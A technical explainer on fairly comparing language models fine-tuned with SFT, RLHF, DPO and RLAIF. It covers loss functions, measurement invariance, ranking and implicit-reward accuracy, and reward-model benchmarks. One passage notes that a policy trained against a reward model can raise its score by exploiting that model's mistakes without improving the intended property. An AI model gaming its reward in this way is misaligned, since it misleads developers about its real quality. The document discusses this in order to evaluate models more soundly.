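# Comparing models trained by SFT, RLHF, DPO and RLAIF with the same evaluation

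## What the four methods optimize and what makes a test fair

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) across a very large body of writing. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on much less data so that it follows instructions and gives answers people find useful. Much of this fine-tuning uses four methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's comparisons of answers to train a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, then trains the language model to score well under it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the same kind of comparisons without the second model. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses comparisons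 made by an AI model instead of people.

Test scores can rank the four methods only if the test measures the same thing in every model. Researchers often run one test on a model from each method and treat the scores as a ranking without checking this. The first thing to check is each method's loss function, the quantity that training minimizes. Training controls whatever appears in the loss, but other quantities can end up with almost any value, and a test may measure one of them.

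### The objectives

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer, and $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives $y$ in reply to $x$. A model viewed as a probability distribution over answers is called a policy. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

SFT needs a dataset $D$ of prompts, each with one good answer $y^+$. Its loss is

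$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y^+|x)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, here over the dataset. The loss reaches zero only when the model gives every example answer probability 1. Nothing in the formula refers to a bad answer. Other answers lose probability only because the probabilities for a prompt must sum to one.

Picking the better of two answers is usually easier than writing an ideal one, so RLHF starts from comparisons. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and chooses; call the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952, supposes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that only the gap between two rewards affects the choice:

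$$p(y_w \succ y_l\,|\,x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of 0 makes the choice a coin toss, and a gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance. To estimate the rewards, developers train a reward model $r_\phi$ with its own parameters $\phi$, usually a copy of the language model whose last layer outputs a single number. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

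Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves this loss unchanged, so a reward of 4.2 means nothing by itself. Pairwise data identify only differences in reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, points out (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026).

In its second step RLHF trains the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

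The average is now over answers that the policy produces, not answers in a dataset. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting point for training, normally the SFT model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy puts probability on answers that the reference model rarely gives. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. The penalty is included because a reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those in its training data. Engineers have commonly maximized this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that samples answers, scores them and limits the size of each update.

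Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The RLHF objective has a known exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\;\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

in which $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over all possible answers. But the equation can run backwards: solved for the reward, it gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards. Now put the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$ and call what remains the implicit reward of an answer, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$. Substituting implicit rewards into the Bradley-Terry loss yields the DPO loss:

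$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

The DPO loss falls whenever the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's rises relative to the same ratio in the reference model. It can fall even when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability drops by a larger factor.

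RLAIF has no formula in this list because the term describes where the preference labels come from. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) give a language model a prompt with two candidate answers and use its probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2" as the preference. They average the results over both answer orders because the labeling model tends to favor one position. Reward-model training and reinforcement learning then run much as in RLHF, with a reward-model loss that accepts soft labels such as 0.6 against 0.4. The DPO loss could use the same labels instead. In a variant called direct-RLAIF, the labeling model grades each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and this grade replaces the reward model's output. A table with one row for "RLAIF" and one for "DPO" therefore mixes the choice of who supplies the preferences with the choice of which loss uses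 them.

Three relatives of DPO come up again later. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set their formulas side by side.

- KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization, from *KTO* (2024)) learns from single answers labeled desirable or undesirable, and maximizes a utility modeled on how people weigh gains and losses.
- SimPO (simple preference optimization, from *SimPO* (2024)) drops the reference model, uses the average log-probability per token, times $\beta$, as the reward, and asks the preferred answer to win by a fixed margin.
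- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization, from *ORPO* (2024)) adds to the SFT loss a term that raises the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one, in a single stage and with no reference model.

### When RLHF and DPO share an optimum

DPO is derived algebraically from the RLHF objective, but the proofs that the two methods reach the same result depend on conditions. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that both reach the best possible policy when the reward model can represent the true reward, the policy can represent the optimal policy, and data and optimization are perfect. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) shows similarly that, for a finite dataset, exact optimization with either method produces the same policy if reward models and policies can express the same set of reward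 functions and the policy class contains the relevant optimum.

Real systems don't meet these conditions, sometimes by a lot. Shi and colleagues cite a well-known case that paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. They also analyze which method a mismatch favors, scoring each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty. RLHF does at least as well as DPO if only the policy is too limited, and DPO does at least as well as RLHF if only the reward model is. If both are too limited, neither method is better in general.

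*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example of the first situation. Three answers have true rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the model starts by giving them equal probability. It has one adjustable parameter, which can raise the first answer's probability only by lowering the second's. Suppose most of the comparisons are between the first and third answers. DPO then adjusts the parameter to fit that pair, which makes the second answer, the best of the three, less likely and lowers the average reward below its starting value. Noise doesn't cause the drop, because the example assumes unlimited data from the true preferences. A different mix of pairs would have produced a different policy, so even in this ideal setting a low DPO score can reflect the mix of pairs in the dataset.

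Narrow data cause a related problem. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that every policy RLHF can find from a given dataset also minimizes the DPO loss, but that RLHF cannot find some of the policies that minimize it. In their example, the reference model never gives one of the possible answers. Under RLHF, the KL penalty keeps that answer's probability at zero, but a policy that gives it 90% of the time can still have zero DPO loss.

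A shared optimum also need not rank every pair the way people do. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, apply the exact solution to a pair of answers. Written without logarithms, their equation is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi^*(y_l|x)} = e^{\,(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))/\beta}\;\cdot\;\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}.$$

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a tenth of the probability of the rejected one, the reward gap is 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Training multiplies the ratio of preferred to rejected by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, so the optimal policy still favors the rejected answer, by about 1 to 0.74. Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if no pair in the data ends up this way. The "only if" looks too strong. With unlimited Bradley-Terry data and a flexible enough policy, the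 DPO loss is smallest at exactly the ratio in the equation above, so both methods arrive at the same policy even when it orders some pairs wrongly, which fits the result of Shi and colleagues. The condition does identify when that shared policy agrees with people on every pair.

### Three answers, two policies

Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, have an example small enough to check by hand. A prompt has three possible answers, and the reference model gives them probabilities (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). The dataset holds one comparison: $y_1$ beats $y_2$. For this pair the DPO loss simplifies to

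$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{0.3\;\pi_\theta(y_2)}{0.2\;\pi_\theta(y_1)}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

which goes to zero as $\pi_\theta(y_2)$ does, whatever positive probability $y_1$ has. The policy (1, 0, 0) has zero DPO loss. So does (0.2, 0, 0.8), which gives the preferred answer less probability than the reference model did and moves most of the rest to an answer that nobody compared with anything.

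The SFT loss, by contrast, is $-\log \pi_\theta(y_1)$, which is 0 for the first policy and 1.61 for the second. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text, is the exponential of the average loss per token. Treating each answer as a single token gives the figures below.

| | Policy (1, 0, 0) | Policy (0.2, 0, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | 0 | 0 |
| SFT loss | 0 | 1.61 |
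| Perplexity on $y_1$ | 1 | 5 |
| Gives $y_1$ more probability than $y_2$ | yes | yes |
| KL divergence from the reference model | 1.20 | 0.29 |

The first policy scores far better than the second on perplexity. The two tie on ranking accuracy, which measures only whether a policy puts the pair in the right order. The second policy has moved much less from the reference model.

RLHF could produce either policy. Fitting a reward model to this one comparison lowers the score of $y_2$ without limit, but the comparison doesn't include $y_3$, so the model's score for $y_3$ is extrapolated from other prompts. If that score exceeds $y_1$'s by about $0.88\beta$, the exact solution is (0.2, 0, 0.8). Xu and colleagues could rule out such a policy only because the reference model in their example gave the third answer probability zero.

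The pattern also appears outside toy cases. Yin and colleagues trained small code models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and tracked the log-probabilities of several kinds of answer for 500 training prompts. Under SFT, the preferred answers gained probability throughout. Under DPO, every tracked kind of answer lost probability, the rejected ones most. The preferred answers lost probability even when DPO followed a round of SFT.

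Whether the policy with perplexity 5 is a worse model depends on $y_3$. If the task is to write code that passes a test suite and $y_3$ fails, the policy is much worse. If $y_3$ is a faster program than any in the dataset, the policy is better. Yin and colleagues suggest DPO after SFT for tasks where the best solution is unknown, in the hope of finding such programs. Perplexity on $y_1$ is 5 in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

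### Measuring the same thing in both models

Psychologists met a version of this problem long ago, when they gave one questionnaire to different groups of people and wanted to compare the results. The condition they settled on is measurement invariance, in a form due to Meredith (1993). Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, apply it to language models. Let $X$ be the score on a test, $\xi$ the underlying property that the test is supposed to measure, and $g$ the group. The test is invariant if

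$$F(X \,|\, \xi = t,\; g) = F(X \,|\, \xi = t) \quad \text{for every } t \text{ and } g,$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the score. In words: among subjects with the same amount of the property, knowing the group tells you nothing more about the score. Here the subjects are trained models and the group is the training method. A simple version treats the score on test item $i$ as $X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\xi + \varepsilon_i$, with an offset $\alpha_i$, a sensitivity $\lambda_i$ and noise $\varepsilon_i$. Invariance fails if, say, DPO training shifts the offset on some items while the property stays put.

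Whether a test meets the condition depends on what it is claimed to measure. If the property is ordering this pair as people do, the two policies in the table have the same amount of it, but their perplexities are 1 and 5, so perplexity is not an invariant measure of pair ordering. The condition does hold if the property is the probability of the preferred answer, because perplexity is a direct function of that probability.

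Sühr and colleagues call invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between groups, and warn against assuming it holds between models with different fine-tuning. Their example is MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam with 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. Fine-tuning on legal text would raise the average score, but calling this a gain in general intelligence would be odd. They do not object to leaderboards used only to rank models on a dataset.

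*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares models before and after instruction tuning. Questionnaire scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.88 points on average. But across the full set of ten values, the changes in questionnaire scores did not consistently match the changes on a separate measure of the same values.

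Invariance can also fail for individual questions. A test item shows differential item functioning when it is harder for one group than for another, even after accounting for the groups' overall difference. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested for this in translated benchmarks using answers from just over 100 models, and traced unstable difficulty to particular items rather than whole languages. Researchers could run the same check with training methods as the groups, but they would need dozens of models per method, and most comparisons have one or two.

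Whether a test measures the same property in both models is a separate question from whether that property matters, though people often merge the two. Perplexity correctly measures the probability a DPO model gives to a text, so it is not unfair to DPO just because DPO never trained for it, as people commonly complain. Someone who wants a model to flag unusual documents needs good probabilities and can fairly hold a bad score against it, while someone who only reads the model's answers has little reason to care. It is also fair to test how often an SFT model orders pairs of answers correctly, even though SFT doesn't train on rejected answers. Similarly, an arithmetic exam can be fair to all four methods, although none of their losses refers to arithmetic.

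### How a comparison fails

Comparisons between training methods go wrong in three main ways. One is objective-probe mismatch. A probe is any test that estimates a property of a trained model, and the mismatch arises when the probe measures a quantity that one method's objective controls directly and another's does not. The clearest example is perplexity on preferred answers, which SFT minimizes and DPO does not constrain. Another is average log-probability per token. SimPO trains on that quantity, so its reward ranks answers the same way as their likelihood at generation time, while in DPO the two rankings often disagree, according to *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025). A subtler example is distance from the reference model. RLHF penalizes it at every step, while in DPO, as Raheja and Pochhi note, the constraint holds only at the optimum, not during training. In each case the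 measurement may be accurate, but it is a mistake to treat it as a measure of general quality.

A comparison also fails when the measure it uses was also used in training. A policy trained to raise one reward model's score will score well on that model, partly by exploiting its mistakes, so the score can rise without any improvement in the property it is meant to measure. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the same technology made both AI preference labels and large-scale evaluation cheap. The AI model that supplies labels during training can therefore easily end up judging the finished models too. Lee and colleagues avoided this by asking people to compare the outputs of RLAIF and RLHF. Any bias in the human judges should favor RLHF, which learned from human labels, but they still chose each method's summaries about half the time.

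Finally, a comparison can mislead even when the test is sound, because two pipelines may differ in data, starting model, optimizer or tuning effort as well as in the objective. A real difference between the models then gets credited to the wrong cause. Xu and colleagues asked why DPO often led academic benchmarks while the best-known commercial chatbots used PPO. They found that large batches, rescaled reward signals and a slowly updated reference model greatly improved PPO, which then beat DPO on every task they tried, from dialogue to programming contests. Differences in tuning may explain much of DPO's earlier lead. When Swamy and colleagues compared training on a fixed dataset with training on fresh samples from the model, they used the DPO loss as the optimizer in both so that a gap could not come from PPO.

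## Scoring fixed pairs of answers

One way to test a fine-tuned model is to take prompts that each have two existing answers, one of which people preferred, and check how often the model scores the preferred answer higher. The result is a single percentage. This test is among those that need the least compute, because the model generates no text and no judge is needed. But "score" can mean two different quantities, and the same DPO model can do well on one and badly on the other.

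### Two accuracies

Ranking accuracy uses the policy's probabilities. A policy gets a pair right when $\pi_\theta(y_w|x) \ge \pi_\theta(y_l|x)$. Reward accuracy uses rewards instead: a pair counts as right when $r(x,y_w) > r(x,y_l)$. For an explicit reward model, the kind RLHF trains, $r$ is the number from the output head. For a DPO model it is the implicit reward. Its constant $\beta$ appears on both sides and drops out, which leaves the condition

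$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)} \;>\; \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}.$$

Ranking accuracy compares the ratio on the left with 1. Implicit reward accuracy compares it with the reference model's ratio. So ranking accuracy depends on where the policy ended up, and implicit reward accuracy depends only on which way training moved it. The two can disagree in both directions:

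| Reference model, preferred : rejected | DPO model, preferred : rejected | Ranking | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1,000 | 58 : 1,000 | wrong | right |
| 10 : 1 | 5 : 1 | right | wrong |

In the top row, training made the preferred answer 58 times as likely relative to the rejected one, which lowers the DPO loss, but the model would still write the rejected answer far more often. In the bottom row, training made the preferred answer less likely relative to the rejected one, but the reference model had favored it so strongly that the trained model still ranks it higher. A copy of the reference model with no preference training has implicit rewards of zero, so it ties on every pair, while its ranking accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%.

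In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) consider ranking accuracy the more important of the two in practice, because people sample answers from the policy, not the ratio. That is a good reason if the model will be a chatbot. Someone who plans to grade other models' answers with a DPO model would use the implicit reward, so they should test that.

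The choice also affects comparisons with RLHF. Reward model benchmarks test RLHF's reward model, not the policy that is later trained with it. For DPO, the same benchmarks use implicit rewards computed from the finished policy. A leaderboard that lists both therefore compares an intermediate product of RLHF with the final product of DPO.

A tester can compare the two policies more fairly by computing ranking accuracy for both, or implicit reward accuracy for both. If reinforcement learning had succeeded perfectly, an RLHF policy's implicit rewards would equal the reward model's scores up to a constant for each prompt. If the policy's implicit reward accuracy is lower than the reward model's accuracy, the difference would therefore show how much the reinforcement learning step lost. For an SFT model, ranking accuracy needs nothing extra, but an implicit reward requires the tester to choose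 a reference, such as the pretrained model.

### The best ranking that training could reach

As the previous section showed, even a perfectly trained policy can rank a pair wrongly if the reference model favors the rejected answer strongly enough. How strongly depends on how far people agree. Let $\alpha$ be the share of raters who prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$. Under the Bradley-Terry model the reward gap between the answers is $\log\big(\alpha/(1-\alpha)\big)$. Write $\rho_{\text{ref}}$ for the preferred answer's probability divided by the rejected answer's under the reference model, and $\rho^*$ for the same ratio under the optimal policy. Substituting the gap into the exact solution, Chen and colleagues obtain

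$$\rho^* = \rho_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Their idealized ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in a dataset for which the right-hand side is greater than 1.

If $\beta = 0.1$, consider the case where the reference model gives the preferred answer a thousandth of the rejected answer's probability. When 60% of raters prefer the answer, the odds are 1.5, and $1.5^{10}$ is about 58. The optimal policy's ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's is then 0.058, so it still ranks the pair wrongly, as in the top row of the table above. When 80% of raters prefer the answer, the odds are 4, $4^{10}$ is about 1.05 million, and the ratio is about 1,049, so the policy ranks the pair correctly.

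The switch happens where the two factors cancel. If $c = \log\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)\big)$ is the size of the reference model's error, the optimal policy gets the pair right only if $\alpha > \sigma(\beta c)$. In the example this threshold is about 67%. But a ratio of 1,000 is small for long answers, because their probabilities are products over hundreds of tokens. If both answers have 200 tokens and the reference model's log-probability per token is 0.25 lower for the preferred one, then $c$ is 50, and more than 99.3% of raters would have to prefer that answer for the optimal policy to reverse the order. With $\beta = 0.01$, the threshold for the same pair would be only 62%.

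So ranking accuracy at the optimum depends on the reference model, on $\beta$ and on how closely the raters agree. Two teams could run the same method perfectly on the same data and report different accuracies because they chose different values of $\beta$. Implicit reward accuracy avoids this problem at the optimum, where the difference in implicit rewards is exactly $\log\big(\alpha/(1-\alpha)\big)$, which is positive whenever a majority prefers the chosen answer. A perfectly trained policy would therefore get every pair right, whatever its reference model.

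Chen and colleagues prove that a policy ranks a pair correctly if and only if its DPO loss on that pair is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. Training starts from a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ on every pair. If the reference model already ranks the pair correctly, any decrease in loss preserves the order. If it favors the wrong answer by 1,000 to 1, the loss has to fall to 0.41 to correct the order, and with $c = 50$ it has to fall to 0.007. The average loss over a dataset can therefore fall a lot while few rankings change.

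### Ranking accuracy in the models of 2024

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy for 16 models with public weights on six preference datasets, using 1,000 examples from each. The preference-tuned models included Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and the DPO models Zephyr 7B and Tulu 2 7B. Most of the preference-tuned models scored below 60% on most of the datasets. These models are old now, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

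The 60% figure needs careful interpretation because two of the datasets, UltraFeedback and StackExchange, can have more than two answers per prompt, and the model got credit only if it ranked all of them correctly. Guessing the order of UltraFeedback's four answers succeeds one time in 24, or about 4%, so an accuracy of 30% would be far above chance on that dataset but far below the 50% expected from guessing on ordinary pairs.

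Reference models also ranked the answer pairs poorly on nearly every dataset. Fine-tuning several pretrained models on only the preferred answers barely improved their rankings, as expected, since the loss ignores rejected answers.

To compare real models with the ideal, Chen and colleagues needed to know what share of raters preferred each answer. Most datasets record only one vote or the majority choice, so they used AlpacaFarm's validation set, where several people had rated each pair. The idealized figures below are medians over a range of values of $\beta$.

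| Model | Ranking accuracy | Idealized | Length-normalized | Idealized, length-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The gaps range from 19 points (Gemma, length-normalized) to 59 points (Llama 2, without normalization). They are large for every model, and the four models' actual accuracies are within two points of each other, so the table gives no reason to prefer one training method.

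The gaps probably overstate how badly training failed. The ideal policy in the formula has learned from the same pairs used in the test, while Zephyr, for example, learned from UltraFeedback, so part of Zephyr's gap must come from transferring to new prompts. The ceilings are also likely too high. When a few raters all agree, the estimated $\alpha$ is 1 and the formula gives an infinite ratio, so Chen and colleagues replaced 1 with a number slightly below it. The resulting odds, raised to the power $1/\beta$, can still outweigh a very large error in the reference model. If true agreement on such a pair were 85%, the ideal policy might well misrank it.

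Length normalization replaces the probability of an answer with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, $\pi_\theta(y|x)^{1/|y|}$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. If the preferred answer has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, and the rejected one has 100 tokens with an average of −0.8, their total log-probabilities are −100 and −80. The policy therefore gives the rejected answer far more probability and fails the pair. With normalization, the preferred answer scores higher and the policy passes. Normalization raised all four models' accuracies by 11 to 14 points because people tend to prefer longer answers.

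The unnormalized version describes the distribution that the model samples from, but it penalizes longer answers. The normalized version removes most of this penalty, but, as Chen and colleagues point out, nobody knows how to sample from a length-normalized distribution, so a good score may not correspond to anything the model does. Normalization also introduces the mismatch described in the previous section, because length-normalized ranking accuracy is the same as reward accuracy for a SimPO model but not for a DPO model.

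Implicit rewards are less sensitive to length in this way. An extra token makes an answer less likely under both the policy and the reference model, and much of this effect cancels in the ratio of the two probabilities.

### What happens to rankings during training

The open models came from different pipelines, so Chen and colleagues also trained their own. They ran DPO on GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, with three random seeds each, using Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. Then they sorted 1,000 of the training pairs by whether the reference model and the model being trained each ranked them correctly.

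The loss fell steadily, mostly because the margin grew on pairs the model already ranked correctly. By the point of lowest validation loss, where a developer would normally stop, training had corrected less than 10% of the pairs that started out wrong. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after that, when the model was overfitting. These pairs were in the training set, so the poor rankings can't be a failure to generalize. They fit the result that correcting a pair with a large initial error requires a loss close to zero, since training normally ends well before that.

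A higher ranking accuracy doesn't reliably mean better answers either. Chen and colleagues tracked Pythia 2.8B through one epoch of DPO and measured its win rate with a GPT-4 judge on 500 answers to training prompts. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early on. As the weights moved further from the starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still going down. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a second set of models, for which they multiplied the reference model's term in the DPO loss by a factor between 0 and 2. This factor controls how strongly the reference model limits changes in the ranking.

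They speculate that pushing the margin too far damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. The three-answer example in the previous section shows how this could happen, since a policy can rank a pair correctly while giving most of its probability to an answer outside the pair. The experiment used one model size, one dataset and no RLHF policy. Still, it gives a reason to distrust a gain in ranking accuracy without some measure of how far the model has moved, because such gains came with better answers early in training and worse ones later.

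### Benchmarks for reward models

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark of this kind, in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. Its main part has about 3,000 prompts in four categories: ordinary chat, hard chat (trick questions and subtly wrong answers), safety and reasoning. Each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected answer, and a model gets credit when it gives the chosen answer a higher reward. A fifth category collects test sets from older preference datasets.

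One of its tables scores DPO models with and without their reference model. The caption mentions ten models, but the table lists 14. Without the reference model, the implicit reward is the policy's log-probability, so the second score is ranking accuracy, apart from any correction for length. The table therefore compares implicit-reward accuracy with ranking accuracy on the same models and pairs.

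All 14 models scored lower without the reference model, by 4.5 to 18.0 points on average. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct fell from 82.2 to 64.2. The categories behaved very differently:

| Category | Change when the reference model is removed |
|---|---|
| Chat | −16.2 to −1.7 points for 11 models, +25.1 to +35.8 for three Qwen models |
| Hard chat | −30.7 to −9.7 |
| Safety | −48.7 to −9.8 |
| Reasoning | −1.6 to +13.7 |

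A plausible explanation for the reasoning results is that many of those pairs are two versions of a program that differ by one or two tokens. Length and topic therefore cancel out, and a language model may well give correct code a higher probability than buggy code before any preference training. In the safety category, a refusal is often paired with a completely different text, so the raw probabilities depend on many things other than which answer is better.

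A different problem, a poor guess at the reference model, may explain why Qwen's models did so badly on ordinary chat with a reference and so much better without one. Lambert and colleagues note that some developers, including Qwen's, don't say which reference model they used in training. When the researchers deliberately scored a DPO model with a similar but wrong reference, its accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. A low implicit reward accuracy can therefore result from the tester's error and not a weakness of the model. Explicit reward models don't carry this risk because they need no reference model.

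DPO models did respectably on most of RewardBench but not on the older preference datasets. On those datasets, the leading classifiers (explicit reward models) scored between 71 and 75, and the leading DPO models scored between 48 and 56. Some classifiers had trained on the matching training data, but others with similar scores had not. The models also differ in base model and preference data. Lambert and colleagues note that developers usually train classifiers for a single epoch and DPO models for longer, and that DPO includes a KL constraint that classifier training lacks. The leaderboard is still useful for choosing a reward model, but these differences make it weak evidence for comparing the two training objectives.

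### A benchmark where DPO leads

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) objected in *RM-Bench* that earlier benchmarks often paired a good answer from a strong model with a bad one from a weak model, so a reward model could pass by recognizing the strong model's style. For most of RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote both answers, and the rejected one contains an error. In one example, two descriptions of Schrödinger's cat differ by a single word, "superposition" or "entanglement". Each answer has a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting, so a plain correct answer can be compared with a wrong one that looks better. On those hard comparisons, the reward model that did best overall, a classifier, scored 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing.

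Liu and colleagues compared classifiers and DPO models trained on the same four preference datasets. The reference model was Tulu 2 13B. Guessing would give a score of 50%.

| Training data | Classifier | DPO with reference model | DPO without reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1 | 62.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 47.8 |

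DPO leads by 2.0 to 5.3 points when scored by the implicit reward, but trails by 3.3 to 9.5 points when scored by the policy's probability alone. Both comparisons use the same models, training data and test pairs, so the reversal comes from the choice of score.

Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO does better here because of the reference model, and cite the drop in accuracy without it as support. The drop doesn't show this, because the DPO loss trains the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities, and removing the reference model leaves a score that training never controlled. Accuracy could fall just as far even if the reference model contributed nothing to DPO's advantage over classifiers.

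Classifiers still take the first 13 places in RM-Bench's top 20, so the benchmark as a whole doesn't favor DPO. The ranked models differ in base model and training data, so the matched comparison is more informative about the methods.

Accuracy on RM-Bench or RewardBench is only a rough guide to how well a policy trained with the reward model will perform. Liu and colleagues correlated four reward models' benchmark scores with the math, code and safety results of policies trained with them using PPO. The correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench ($p = 0.07$) and 0.21 for RewardBench ($p = 0.51$). Both correlations are weak evidence because they come from so few reward models.

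### When the right answer depends on the prompt

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) built a test where no answer is better in general. They had language models write four correct answers to each of 1,097 questions, differing in formality, length, technicality and other aspects of style. For each answer, they then wrote a prompt that makes it the most suitable of the four. For a question about armed robbery, for example, one prompt comes from someone drafting legal documents and another from someone preparing a workshop for teenagers.

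Each answer is right for its own prompt and wrong for the other three. A reward model that always favors the longest or most formal answer would therefore score exactly 50% on pairs and 25% when picking the best of four answers, so RMGAP is a good check on whether a reward model uses the prompt at all.

The closest to a controlled comparison is between two versions of Tulu 3 8B. The explicit reward model scored 62.7% on pairs and 39.3% at picking the best of four answers, while the DPO model scored 55.4% and 31.1%. Zephyr, the only other DPO model tested, scored 54.5% on pairs. Zhou and Li conclude that explicit reward heads evaluate answers better than DPO policies do. Two DPO models are weak evidence for that, and although the Tulu models share a base, Zhou and Li don't report that they share preference data. Having an explicit head also didn't guarantee a good score, since RM-Mistral-7B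 has one and scored 50.0% on pairs.

Another result suggests a reason for the low DPO scores. Zhou and Li also scored answers by the log-probability that an ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, gives them, with more weight on the early tokens. Without any reward training, this method got 61.3% on pairs, well above either DPO model. A chat model has already learned to use formal language when asked for a legal definition. In a DPO model, that ability may come mostly from the reference model, whose probabilities the implicit reward divides out. The implicit reward then reflects only the change due to preference training, which may have little to do with matching style to the prompt. This is only a guess, because the comparison is between different base models, but it would be easy to check by scoring the Tulu DPO model and its reference on plain log-probability.

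### Why the two kinds of reward generalize differently

The benchmarks don't show whether implicit rewards are worse because of how they work or because of differences in training. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, removed most of those differences by training explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models, on the same pairs, with the same Bradley-Terry loss. Only the formula for the reward differed. The explicit model multiplies the network's hidden representation of the prompt and answer (the vector of activations from which it would predict the next token) by a learned vector. The implicit model uses the log-ratio of probabilities.

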